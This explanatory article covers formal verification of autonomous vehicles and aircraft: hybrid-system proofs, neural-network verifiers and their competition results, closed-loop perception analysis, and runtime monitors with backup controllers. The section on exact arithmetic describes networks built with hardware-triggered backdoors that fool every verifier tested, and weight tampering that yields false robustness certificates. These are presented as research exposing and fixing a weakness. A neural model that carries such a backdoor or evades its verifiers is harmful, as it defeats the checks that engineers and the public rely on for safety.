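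Model checking suits the rules layer because rules usually involve a limited number of distinct conditions. In the reactions layer, position and speed change continuously, so engineers cannot list all the states. In the principles layer, the hardest part is often deciding which property to prove.

### Proofs about software and motion

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to prevent mid-air collisions. When another aircraft comes too close, the system gives the pilot advice, such as to climb or descend. It chooses from a few options, but the safety of its advice depends on how the aircraft move continuously. Engineers call this combination of discrete choices and continuous motion a hybrid system. They can describe the software as a program and the motion with differential equations, then use a theorem prover such as KeYmaera X to prove properties of both together.

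Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, worked out the positions and speeds from which each piece of advice is safe. These make up its safe region, L. The central theorem, as *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates it, has this form:

`(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol`

The part before the arrow means that simple initial conditions hold and the current advice is safe. The square brackets mean "after every possible run of the program inside". In each cycle, the system either issues new advice or keeps the old advice (the symbol ∪ means "or"). The test ?L discards any run in which the new advice would be unsafe. The pilot then accelerates and the aircraft move. The star repeats the cycle any number of times, and nocol means the aircraft have not collided.

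No computer could check all these runs, because there are infinitely many. The proof instead uses a loop invariant, a statement that remains true after every cycle. Here the invariant is essentially that the aircraft are in the safe region for the current advice. The prover has to establish that the invariant is true at the start, that one cycle cannot make it false, and that the aircraft have not collided whenever it is true. The result then holds for any number of cycles.

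A numerical example shows why the assumptions about the pilot matter. The proof treats a collision as one aircraft entering a flat cylinder around the other. Aviation authorities usually define a near mid-air collision as less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet vertically. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, 8,000 feet apart and closing at 800 feet per second. They will be within 500 feet horizontally after about 9.4 seconds. One pilot is advised to climb at 25 feet per second and accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared until the aircraft reaches that rate. If the pilot responds at once, the aircraft will have climbed about 195 feet by then, but if the pilot takes five seconds to respond, it will have climbed only about 70 feet, which is less than the 100 feet needed.

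L must guarantee enough separation at every moment of the encounter. Its most natural definition quantifies over time ("at every moment t, the aircraft are far enough apart"), which is convenient for a proof but awkward to evaluate. Jeannin and colleagues therefore also derived an explicit version, which let them compare the safe regions with the real system.

The comparison was necessary because ACAS X looks up its advice in a large table instead of calculating L. According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), the table divides a five-dimensional space into 29,212,664 regions and gives rise to at least half a trillion cases, so proving the motion safe separately for each case would be infeasible. The theorem applies to any system that issues only advice that passes the test ?L, so the researchers checked whether the advice in the table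 would pass. They found that parts of the table were provably safe, but they also found counterexamples, in which an aircraft that followed the table's advice could come too close to the other one. These are collisions in the model, under its assumptions about the pilot and the intruder, not recorded accidents. ACAS X was still in development, so the counterexamples gave its designers specific cases to examine.

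The original proofs considered only motion in a vertical plane and severely limited what the intruder could do. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* removes some of these limits by treating the encounter as a game in which the two pilots decide independently. The original ACAS X proof also took experts hundreds of hours, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a method that derives the explicit safe region automatically.

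### Software for changing lanes

Choosing a tool involves deciding what kind of answer would be useful. In *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019) applied three tools to software that manages lane changes in an automated car. The requirement was that the car could change lanes only to the side it had indicated.

For two of the tools, Supremica and the model checker for the language TLA+, the researchers translated the existing code into models by hand. Both tools produced a counterexample, and reviews and simulation confirmed that it came from a real bug in the code rather than the translation. The third tool, SPARK, works on code written in a version of the programming language Ada. Programmers attach a contract to each procedure, stating what must be true before and after it runs, and SPARK tries to prove that the code satisfies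 the contract. The researchers rewrote the software in Ada but struggled to break the requirement down into contracts for individual procedures. SPARK could not prove some of these contracts, and the researchers often could not tell whether the code or the contract was at fault. However, SPARK automatically checked for errors such as division by zero, which the abstract models did not cover.

In his doctoral thesis, *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods*, Selvaraj (2022) reports an attempt to learn a model from the code automatically instead of translating the code by hand. One learning algorithm failed to produce a model. Another succeeded, but only after the researchers merged some of the code's variables, which made the original requirement difficult to express. They did not verify the learned model.

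Selvaraj and his co-authors also used KeYmaera X to verify a controller meant to keep the car from hitting an object in front. They proved that the car never exceeds a critical speed at or beyond a critical position. They assumed without proof that this is enough to avoid a collision.

The thesis also explains how a faulty controller can pass verification even when the proof is valid. Modellers have to exclude situations that no controller could cope with, such as an obstacle that appears directly in front of a fast car. They do this with tests like ?L, which discard runs that break an assumption. A badly written assumption may discard exactly the runs in which the controller makes a mistake. A controller that never brakes then passes, because in every remaining run the obstacles move out of its way. In another type of error, the assumptions remove every situation in which the controller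 needs to act, or even every possible run. Selvaraj and his co-authors proved conditions under which neither error can occur. Other modelling errors remain possible, and Selvaraj leaves them to future research.

### Combining tools on an inspection rover

No single tool covers a whole robot, so engineers must combine results. Dennis describes work on platoons, in which cars follow one another closely behind a lead vehicle with a human driver. AJPF could prove that a car never starts to join a platoon without the leader's agreement, but its property language could not express a limit on how long joining takes. The researchers checked the timing with another model checker, UPPAAL, using a simplified model of the agent. Combining the two results therefore also requires reason to believe that the simplified agent behaves like the real one.

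In *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues checked the design of a rover that explores a square grid indoors. The rover must find places that are hotter than expected, visit them and recharge when necessary. They wrote 28 requirements in FRETISH and used two main approaches to check them. The first used CoCoSim, which translates designs from the engineering software Simulink for the model checker Kind 2. Each component has a contract, and Kind 2 checks whether the contracts together imply a requirement on the whole system. The second used Event-B, a theorem-proving method based on sets, for the component that plans routes.

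| Requirement | CoCoSim with Kind 2 | Event-B |
|---|---|---|
| The rover never runs out of battery | Proved for the navigation system in under 20 seconds | Not covered |
| The rover never hits an obstacle | Not proved for the system | Proved that no planned route includes a known obstacle |
| The rover visits every hot place it can reach | Proved for grids of up to 4 × 4 | Proved that the planner chooses the shortest of its routes |

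The proof about hot places took minutes on a 3 × 3 grid and hours on a 4 × 4 grid. On larger grids, it had not finished after several days. Recording which squares the rover has visited gives 65,536 combinations on a 4 × 4 grid and more than 33 million on a 5 × 5 grid, before counting obstacles or temperatures. Event-B avoided this problem because its proofs apply to a general grid and do not list the states.

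Neither tool fully covered the collision requirement. CoCoSim had no model of the vision component, and Event-B dealt only with the set of obstacles that the planner receives. The proof therefore shows that the rover will not plan a route through any obstacle in that set, but not that the set includes every obstacle or that the rover will follow the planned route.

Neither tool could show that the Simulink, Kind 2 and Event-B models described the same rover, so Bourbouh and colleagues relied on manual reviews where they had no automatic check. They also changed the design to make verification easier, for instance by giving each square a single number instead of two coordinates. They could do this because they started using formal methods early and did not have a finished robot. Some requirements still needed physical tests, including the requirement that the rover's recorded position match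 its actual position. Almost everything else depended on that requirement, since even a perfect route is unsafe if the rover starts from the wrong square.

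## Verifying neural networks, alone and in the control loop

The proofs in the previous section took the vision system's output as given, but in many autonomous vehicles a neural network produces that output. A trained network is a mathematical function that turns numbers, such as pixel brightnesses, into other numbers, so engineers can prove statements about its output even though a reviewer cannot read rules off it.

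A verification query consists of a network, a region of inputs and a condition that the output must satisfy for every input in the region. One common query concerns local robustness. Its region contains all the images very close to a given image, for instance those in which no brightness value differs by more than one level out of 255, and its condition is that the network gives them all the same label. Testing could never cover such a region. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, and if each can stay the same or move one level up or down, the number of possible images has more than 1,400 digits.

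### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks consist mainly of weighted sums and a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. It adds them to get s = x1 + x2, and its output is:

`y = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)`

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest approach is to work out the range of each term separately. Since s lies between 0 and 2, so does ReLU(s), and ReLU(s − 1) lies between 0 and 1. Their difference therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, this method cannot prove the requirement.

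The true range of y is from 0 to 1. For y to reach 2, the first term would have to be 2, which needs s = 2, while the second was 0, which needs s to be at most 1. The interval method includes 2 because it ignores that both terms depend on the same s.

A better method bounds each term with straight lines in s instead of fixed numbers. The first term equals s, because s is never negative. The second is zero until s reaches 1 and then rises, so its graph has a kink. Over the whole range it lies between 0 and the line s/2. So y is at least s − s/2 = s/2, which is never negative, and at most s − 0 = s, which can be as large as 2. The lower bound of 0 is now exact, but the upper bound of 2 has not improved.

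Splitting the problem at the kink solves this. If s is at most 1, the second term is 0 and y = s, which is at most 1. If s is at least 1, the second term is s − 1 and y = s − (s − 1) = 1. In both cases y is at most 1, so the requirement holds. The straight lines are still needed after the split, because plain intervals would give y a range from 0 to 2 in the second case.

Verifiers do the same with networks of many layers, carrying bounds forward from each layer to the next, which is called bound propagation. If the bounds are too loose to settle the query, the verifier splits the problem into smaller ones and bounds each separately, a procedure called branch and bound. The verifier stops when it has proved the requirement for every piece, found a counterexample or run out of time. If the requirement were that y never exceeds 0.9, the input x1 = x2 = 0.5 would be a counterexample, since it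 gives y = 1.

Every ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative may double the number of cases, as each extra variable does in model checking. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) notes that methods that aim for an exact answer face an NP-complete problem, so no known exact method avoids such growth in the worst case. Good verifiers try to reduce the number of splits. In the example, the line s − 1 also lies below the second term, and using it instead of 0 gives y ≤ s − (s − 1) = 1 without a split. One leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, searches for such lines automatically and runs much of the computation on a graphics processor.

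### How large a network verifiers can handle

Researchers compare their tools at an annual competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted for, and 9 extended ones. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and scored zero if it gave no answer. The organisers scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100, so the highest possible total on the regular track was 1,600. Eight teams entered and one withdrew.

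| Tool | Score on the regular track | Queries credited as solved, out of 2,699 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 (95%) |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 (90%) |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 (78%) |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 (69%) |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 (41%) |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 (59%) |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 (53%) |

The winner's 95 per cent is partly due to one benchmark, which supplied 1,080 of the queries and used networks with only about 4,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Without that benchmark, the winner's share would be 92 per cent. On a benchmark of larger image classifiers, with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN solved 64.5 per cent.

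Progress is clearest on the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft to turn to avoid a collision. The 45 networks each have 300 neurons, five inputs and five outputs. When researchers first checked the networks' properties, some queries took days and others never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query.

The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool solved all 18 queries about it, but some of them allowed only one pixel to change. It solved only 125 of 200 queries about two vision transformers, which have a more complicated design but fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The team that proposed this benchmark had removed the easy queries, so the result probably understates how well the tool would do on a random selection. Even so, the number of parameters alone is a poor guide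 to difficulty, because the type of network and the size of the input region also matter.

One benchmark tested the verifiers on 50 false properties. Its designers had hidden the counterexamples so that standard searches would miss them. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, found a counterexample to every property. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18, and the main scoring system gave them points for these. The organisers also tried a second scoring system, which accepted a counterexample even if it fell short of violating the property by up to a millionth. This raised the number of wrong answers from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 2 to 20 for CORA.

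The organisers had introduced the tolerance because they discovered that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, so an input could violate a property on the verifier's machine and satisfy it on the organisers'. They had not seen this in earlier competitions, and Kaulen and colleagues left open how future ones should deal with it. The next competition took place in Lisbon in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers again ran every tool themselves on standard cloud hardware.

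### Proofs about exact arithmetic

Hardware affects the output because computers round numbers. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, a computer rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216. If it adds 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracts 16,777,216, it gets 0, but if it subtracts first, it gets 1. In double precision, which keeps more digits, both orders give 1. Computers that add many numbers in parallel may also change the order from one run to the next, so a network can give slightly different outputs for the same image.

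A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true of what it analysed. Szász and colleagues observe that existing verifiers analyse the network as a function computed with exact numbers, whereas a vehicle runs a program that rounds its calculations. They prove that bounds on the exact function may not hold for the program. Running the verifier with more precision does not help, because the vehicle's computer still rounds.

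To show that the difference can be dangerous, they built networks with hidden backdoors that respond to the computer running them. A sum like the one above equals 0 on one machine and 1 on another, so it can act as a switch that lets the network behave normally on the first machine and give wrong labels on the second. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. Ordinary testing could also miss the backdoor if the testers used a different type of computer from the one in the vehicle.

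These networks were built as attacks, so they do not show how often rounding matters in an ordinary network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, investigated both kinds of network with a fast way of certifying robustness. For each image, the certifier calculates the gap between the winning label's score and every other label's score. For each pair of labels, it uses an upper limit, L, on how quickly the gap can change as the image changes. It certifies the image as robust up to a distance ε if every gap is larger than L × ε. For example, if the smallest gap is 2, L is 5 for every pair of labels and ε is 0.3, no gap can shrink by more than 1.5, so the label cannot change.

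Murray tested a certifier that other researchers had formally verified and that made no rounding errors of its own. For each of three image classifiers, he found certified images with a close neighbour that the network labelled differently. These false certificates occurred at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far below the standard distances for these networks, which are between 0.141 and 0.3. When he searched around ordinary test images at the standard distances, he found no false certificates.

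He then changed the weights of the first network, which reads handwritten digits. He added one million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and made the output layer subtract the same contribution. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel out. In single precision, the large numbers leave few digits for the useful signal. The network still read 98.33 per cent of the test digits correctly, down from 98.40 per cent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of these certificates were false. Similar changes to the other two networks produced at least 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5 and 7.9 per cent of each network's total.

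Murray's solution is to require a larger gap, one that exceeds L × ε plus a limit on the rounding error for every image in the region. The new certifier rejected all the false certificates he had found and took only milliseconds per image. On most of the networks it also rejected few valid certificates. It rejected more of them on a network for small colour photographs, but Murray recovered most of these by first running the network in higher precision to measure its behaviour.

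The method covers fairly simple networks, in which each layer connects fully to the next, and assumes standard rounding. A theorem prover has checked the mathematics, but not the Python program that certifies networks. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as another possible solution, since it makes rounding error easier to limit. The experiments suggest that rounding is a small risk for engineers who train their own network in the usual way. The risk is more serious if the weights come from someone they do not trust, because a conventional certificate could look the same whether or not that person had tampered with them.

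### From a network to a vehicle

A sound proof of local robustness shows that a network's label stays the same under small changes to particular images. It does not show that a vehicle is safe, because the label may be wrong and the proof does not cover what happens when the vehicle acts on the network's output. A single bad estimate may do no harm if the next one corrects it, but a small error that is always in the same direction can gradually steer a vehicle off the road. Sasaki and colleagues, who ran a competition in 2026 for control systems that contain neural networks, describe VNN-COMP as concerned with open-loop properties, which are properties of the network alone. Their own competition deals with closed-loop behaviour, in which the network's output affects its next input.

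A proof about the network can lead directly to a proof about the vehicle when the input is simple. Suppose a vehicle is e metres to one side of a line and a network sets how far to move it back. If a verifier proves that the correction is between 0.3 and 0.7 times e for every e between −1 and 1, then each step leaves at most 70 per cent of the offset, so a vehicle that starts within a metre of the line stays within a metre of it. Staying within a metre is a loop invariant, like the one in the ACAS X proof.

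VNN-COMP 2025 included a benchmark of this kind, covering nine control tasks with two to six state variables each. Each network in the benchmark combined a controller, the system's equations of motion and a proposed safe region. The tools had to determine whether every state in the region was safe and whether the system would always remain inside it. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 queries.

When the system uses a camera, the network receives an image instead of e. To use the same method, engineers would need a mathematical description of every image the camera might take at each position, in all kinds of light and weather. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by replacing the camera and the network with a table of how often the network makes each mistake.

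### Keeping an aircraft on the taxiway

The case study was an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to the line. A controller uses these estimates to choose whether to go straight, turn left or turn right. The system fails if the aircraft moves more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

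The researchers divided position into five classes (far left, left, centre, right and far right) and heading into three. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which they knew the true position and heading. The table, called a confusion matrix, shows how often the network confused one heading with another. The figures in brackets are shares of the row total.

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
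|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) |
| Left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) |
| Right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) |

For example, the first row contains 7,035 images, of which the network classified 4,748 correctly. In the model, when the aircraft is pointing straight ahead, the network therefore recognises this with a probability of 4,748/7,035, or 0.675. The researchers made a similar table for position.

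They then built a Markov chain, a model that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. In each cycle, the model picks an estimated position and heading at random, using the probabilities in the tables. The controller chooses its action from these estimates, and the aircraft moves to a new position and heading. The researchers used the probabilistic model checker PRISM to answer this query:

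`P=? [F (cte = −1)]`

P=? means "compute the probability", F means "eventually", and cte is the distance from the centre line, with −1 meaning "off the taxiway". A second query is for the probability of turning too far.

The published probabilities make it possible to work out the first answer by hand for three moves. The aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight ahead. The most likely way to leave the taxiway involves three mistakes in a row:

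1. The controller turns right when it should go straight, usually because the network has estimated that the aircraft is pointing left. This has a probability of 0.266, and it leaves the aircraft to the right of the line and pointing right.
2. The controller goes straight when it should turn left. This has a probability of 0.199, and the aircraft is now on the far right.
3. The controller goes straight again, with a probability of 0.172, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

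Multiplying these gives about 0.0091. Leaving on the left adds only about 0.00006, because the network is much better at recognising when the aircraft is pointing left. The total is roughly 0.009, or nearly one run in a hundred, after only three moves. Longer runs carry more risk. With a limit of 30 steps, PRISM calculated the risk in less than a tenth of a second.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a runtime guard that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. They recorded the activity of neurons in the network's later layers for a separate set of 5,554 images, and used a learning program to find patterns that occurred only when the network's estimate was wrong by more than a metre or 5 degrees. One such pattern appeared for 755 images. When the guard detects one of these patterns, it rejects the image and the camera takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the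 system switches to a safe state.

| | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Images accepted | 11,108 | 9,125 (82.1%) |
| Correct position class | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Correct heading class | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Probability of leaving the taxiway within three moves | 0.009 | 0.004 |

The last row again comes from multiplying the published probabilities. The guard improves the network's accuracy by only a few percentage points, but it reduces the risk by more than half. This is because leaving the taxiway takes several mistakes in a row, and the guard makes each one less likely.

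### How certain the figures are

A probability estimated from a sample of images may differ from the true probability. The figure of 0.675 comes from 7,035 images, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is narrow, from about 0.66 to 0.69. But only 629 images show the aircraft on the far right, where a mistake matters most. The network placed 24 per cent of these in the centre, with a confidence interval of about 21 to 27 per cent.

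Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to combine all these uncertainties into a confidence interval for the final answer. At confidence levels from 95 to 99 per cent, the intervals were narrower with the guard than without it. However, FACT is much slower than PRISM and could not analyse cases with more than three moves within two hours.

To get even this limited result, the researchers had to treat mistakes that never occurred in the data as impossible. The table contains no cases where the aircraft pointed left and the network estimated right, but seeing none in 2,101 images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14 per cent. In a smaller example where the researchers could include such mistakes, the interval changed very little.

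The confidence intervals do not account for errors in the model's assumptions. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are a representative sample of what the camera will see and that conditions do not change over time. If the sample contains no images of snow, the intervals provide no evidence about performance in snow, and adding more images of dry taxiways would narrow them without changing that.

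The model also assumes that mistakes are independent. It picks the errors in position and heading separately, although a shadow might affect both. It also picks the errors for each image independently of earlier images, but one cause can produce mistakes on several images in a row, as with the pedestrian in dark clothing. The probability of 0.009 came from multiplying 0.266, 0.199 and 0.172. If a low sun caused all three mistakes, the probability could be as high as 0.172, the smallest of the three and about 19 times 0.009. The confusion matrices would be the same in both cases, because they do not record which mistakes occur together over time.

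The guard depends on this assumption too. It rejects 17.9 per cent of images, so if rejections were independent, ten in a row would occur about three times in 100 million. In fog, the guard might reject every image. The system would then stop much more often than the model predicts, which is safer than carrying on but still a problem for an airport. The model also keeps the aircraft in the same place while the camera takes more images, so it leaves out any drift.

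### Treating bright and dark conditions separately

Lighting is one cause of mistakes that persists from image to image. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of the bright images but only 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. They built a separate Markov chain for each condition and used the chains to analyse scenarios, which are fixed-length periods in one condition.

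For each scenario, the researchers calculated the probability of failure from every possible starting state, and the probability of ending in each of the other states. This let them join scenarios without repeating the whole calculation. The following table covers two scenarios of 20 steps each. They assumed a probability of at least 0.9 that the aircraft started on the line and pointing straight ahead, and calculated the worst case.

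| Conditions | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| All images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure of 0.307 comes from a model that ignores lighting, as the original study did. This amounts to assuming that the light can change at random from one image to the next. The pooled figure is ten times the figure for an aircraft that stays in bright light and little more than half the figure for one that stays in the dark. An airline that used the system only in bright conditions would therefore get a much better estimate from the separate models. Even in bright light, however, the chance of failure in 40 steps is 3 per cent, which is far too high for an aircraft in regular use.

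Engineers often cannot know in what order conditions will occur. Watson and colleagues therefore proved a rule that works for any order. The engineer first finds a condition on where the aircraft is likely to be, for instance that it is close to the line with a probability of at least 0.9. An automatic solver then checks two things for every scenario. If the condition is true at the start, the probability of failure during the scenario must be at most ε, and if the aircraft has not failed, the condition must be true again at the end. The probability of failure over k scenarios, in any order, is then at most:

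`1 − (1 − ε)^k`

If ε is 0.001, the bound is about 0.095 for 100 scenarios and 0.63 for 1,000. It approaches 1 as k increases, so ε must be very small for long journeys. The real risk may be lower, since the rule assumes the worst in every scenario. The engineer must also find a suitable starting condition. Without one, ε has to cover an aircraft that starts each scenario in the worst position, and Watson and colleagues warn that the result may then be too high to be useful.

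The same method was applied to a simulated model racing car, with left turns, right turns and straights as the scenarios. From a good starting position, the car's worst-case probability of failure was 0.069 over four right turns and 0.338 over four left turns. The designers could allow it on a clockwise track while they improved its left turns. The analysis was based on the assumption that the controller always correctly identified which kind of track it was on.

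The method relaxes the assumption that conditions stay the same, but only for conditions that an expert has listed and for which there are enough images. Within a scenario, the model still treats mistakes as independent, so it would not capture the effect of a dirty lens that hides part of the taxiway for the whole journey.

### Using a learned model of the camera

Another approach keeps the perception network in the proof and adds a second network that imitates the camera. One of the VNN-COMP 2025 benchmarks did this for an aircraft on a taxiway. The second network produces an image from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Since the combined network has only these four inputs, a verifier can check it for whole ranges of positions and surroundings. The tools had to check whether its output stayed close to a simpler model of the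 controller, and six of the seven solved all 60 queries.

This proof does not rely on error rates or assume that mistakes are independent. If it succeeds, it covers every image that the second network can produce from the chosen input ranges. But that network also learned from data, and two numbers cannot describe everything that might change on a taxiway. If the network never produces an image with a puddle that reflects the sky, the proof does not apply when the real camera captures one. The engineers still have to compare the artificial images with real ones, and they have to rely on testing to do so.

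## Monitors and backup controllers during operation

Engineers who cannot prove enough about a controller before deployment can limit what it does during operation. In this approach, called runtime assurance, a monitor checks the system while it runs, and a simpler controller takes over when the system is about to become unsafe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a turn at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity). The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The Auto GCAS system predicted that the aircraft would hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

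The main controller in that case was a person. The method works the same way for a neural network, because the monitor needs only the system's state and the controller's proposed command.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture. Its main controller does the job well but is too complicated to verify, while its backup controller is simple enough to verify but may do the job badly or not at all. A monitor decides between them in every control cycle:

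1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses a model of the system to predict the state that the command would lead to.
3. If that state is in a region called the safe set, the command goes through.
4. If it is not, the system carries out the backup controller's command instead.

The safe set leaves out some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit the wall, but no controller can stop it in time. Hobbs and colleagues work with a vehicle that moves straight towards a wall and can accelerate or brake by at most 1 m/s². From a speed of v it needs v²/2 metres to stop, so at a distance of d metres it is in the safe set if:

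`h = 2d − v² ≥ 0`

Suppose the vehicle is 1 metre from the wall, moving at 1.3 m/s, and the main controller commands full acceleration. h is 0.31, so the vehicle could still stop in time. After accelerating for a tenth of a second, it would be 0.865 metres from the wall and moving at 1.4 m/s, and h would be −0.23. The monitor therefore rejects the command and the vehicle brakes. Full braking keeps h at 0.31, and the vehicle stops about 15 centimetres from the wall.

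The guarantee requires that the backup be able to keep the system safe from then on, starting from any state that the monitor accepts. The proof uses a loop invariant, as the ACAS X proof did. If the system starts in the safe set, an accepted command keeps it there because the monitor has checked the next state, and a backup command keeps it there because of this requirement. The proof does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can retrain or replace that controller without repeating the proof. ASTM International has published a standard for unmanned aircraft based on this design.

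Few systems have a safe set as simple as the one in the example, so the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that the system stays safe. Auto GCAS does this with a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up, which it starts when the simulated path comes too close to the terrain. A simulation has to stop at some point, so it must end in a state that is safe indefinitely, such as a parked car or an aircraft flying in a clear circle. The longer the simulation, the more an error in the model or the sensor data can distort the result.

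Designers must also decide when to return control to the main controller. If they return it as soon as the danger has passed, the system may switch rapidly between controllers, which can wear out its motors or upset its passengers. Auto GCAS therefore continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. It also records every intervention, which gives engineers field data for updating their safety argument.

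### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, includes a formula for the edge of the safe set when one car follows another. The formula covers a worst case in which the lead car brakes as hard as it can. The following car accelerates throughout its response time, then brakes at no less than a stated minimum rate. The smallest safe gap is:

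`d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)`

Here v is the following car's speed and u is the lead car's. The response time is ρ, the following car's maximum acceleration during that time is a, its minimum braking is b, and the lead car's maximum braking is B. If the result is negative, the formula sets the gap to zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The following car reaches 21 m/s before it brakes.

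| Distance in metres | Own braking of 4 m/s² | Own braking of 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Following car, during the response time | 10.25 | 10.25 |
| Following car, while braking | 55.125 | 36.75 |
| Lead car, while braking (subtracted) | 25 | 25 |
| Smallest safe gap | 40.4 | 22.0 |

The proof for each gap is valid, but it rules out a collision only if the braking values are correct. Suppose the designers assume 6 m/s² and the car keeps a gap of 22.0 metres, but on a wet road it can brake at only 4 m/s². If the lead car makes an emergency stop, the following car hits it at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h. If the lead car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, its stopping distance is 5 metres shorter, so the gap must be 5 metres larger.

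These values have to come from tests of tyres, brakes and road surfaces, because no proof can establish them. Cautious values also make the required gap longer. A gap of 40.4 metres is about two seconds of travel at this speed, and on a busy road another driver may move into it and make the gap unsafe again.

### Checking each plan instead of the backup

A verified backup controller is hard to design for a system with complicated physics, such as a group of aircraft that must avoid one another. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for one. The backup controller can be a neural network or any other unverified program, because the monitor checks every plan the backup produces.

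In each cycle, the main controller proposes a command and the backup controller builds a plan that begins with it. A car's plan might be to carry on for one more step, then steer to the side of the road and stop. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe and ends in a state where the car can safely remain, the car carries out the first command and stores the rest. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the car carries out the next command from the last plan that passed.

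Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the monitor accepts only safe plans. However, a monitor that rejected every new plan would also meet these conditions, and the car would pull over. They therefore also prove that the main controller stays in charge if its commands always leave some safe plan available, the backup controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

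In one simulation, neural networks steered 15 aircraft across a circle, and two of the aircraft collided. With the monitor in place, all 15 crossed in a pattern that resembled a roundabout and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

Engineers must verify the backup in advance in the original Simplex design, but the black-box version leaves more of the checking to the monitor during operation. If wind or other disturbances affect the system, the monitor has to calculate every state the plan might lead to and finish before the next command is due. Both designs need an accurate model of the system.

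### Adjusting commands with barrier functions

Simplex either accepts a command or replaces it. A control barrier function lets the system adjust the command instead. As before, h is a number that is zero or more whenever the system is in the safe set. The rule is that h must not fall too quickly:

`dh/dt ≥ −αh`

The left side is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses (more generally, αh can be replaced by any suitable increasing function of h). When h is large, the system may approach the edge of the safe set quickly. As h shrinks, the system must slow its approach, and when h is zero, h may not fall at all. So if h starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative. A small optimisation program picks, from the commands that satisfy the rule, the one closest to the main controller's command.

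For the vehicle and the wall, the rule limits the acceleration to αh/(2v) − 1. The table shows the limit at a speed of 1 m/s with α set to 1.

| Distance to the wall | h | Greatest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 4 | 1 m/s² (no restriction) |
| 2 m | 3 | 0.5 m/s² |
| 1 m | 1 | −0.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 0.5 m | 0 | −1 m/s² (full braking) |

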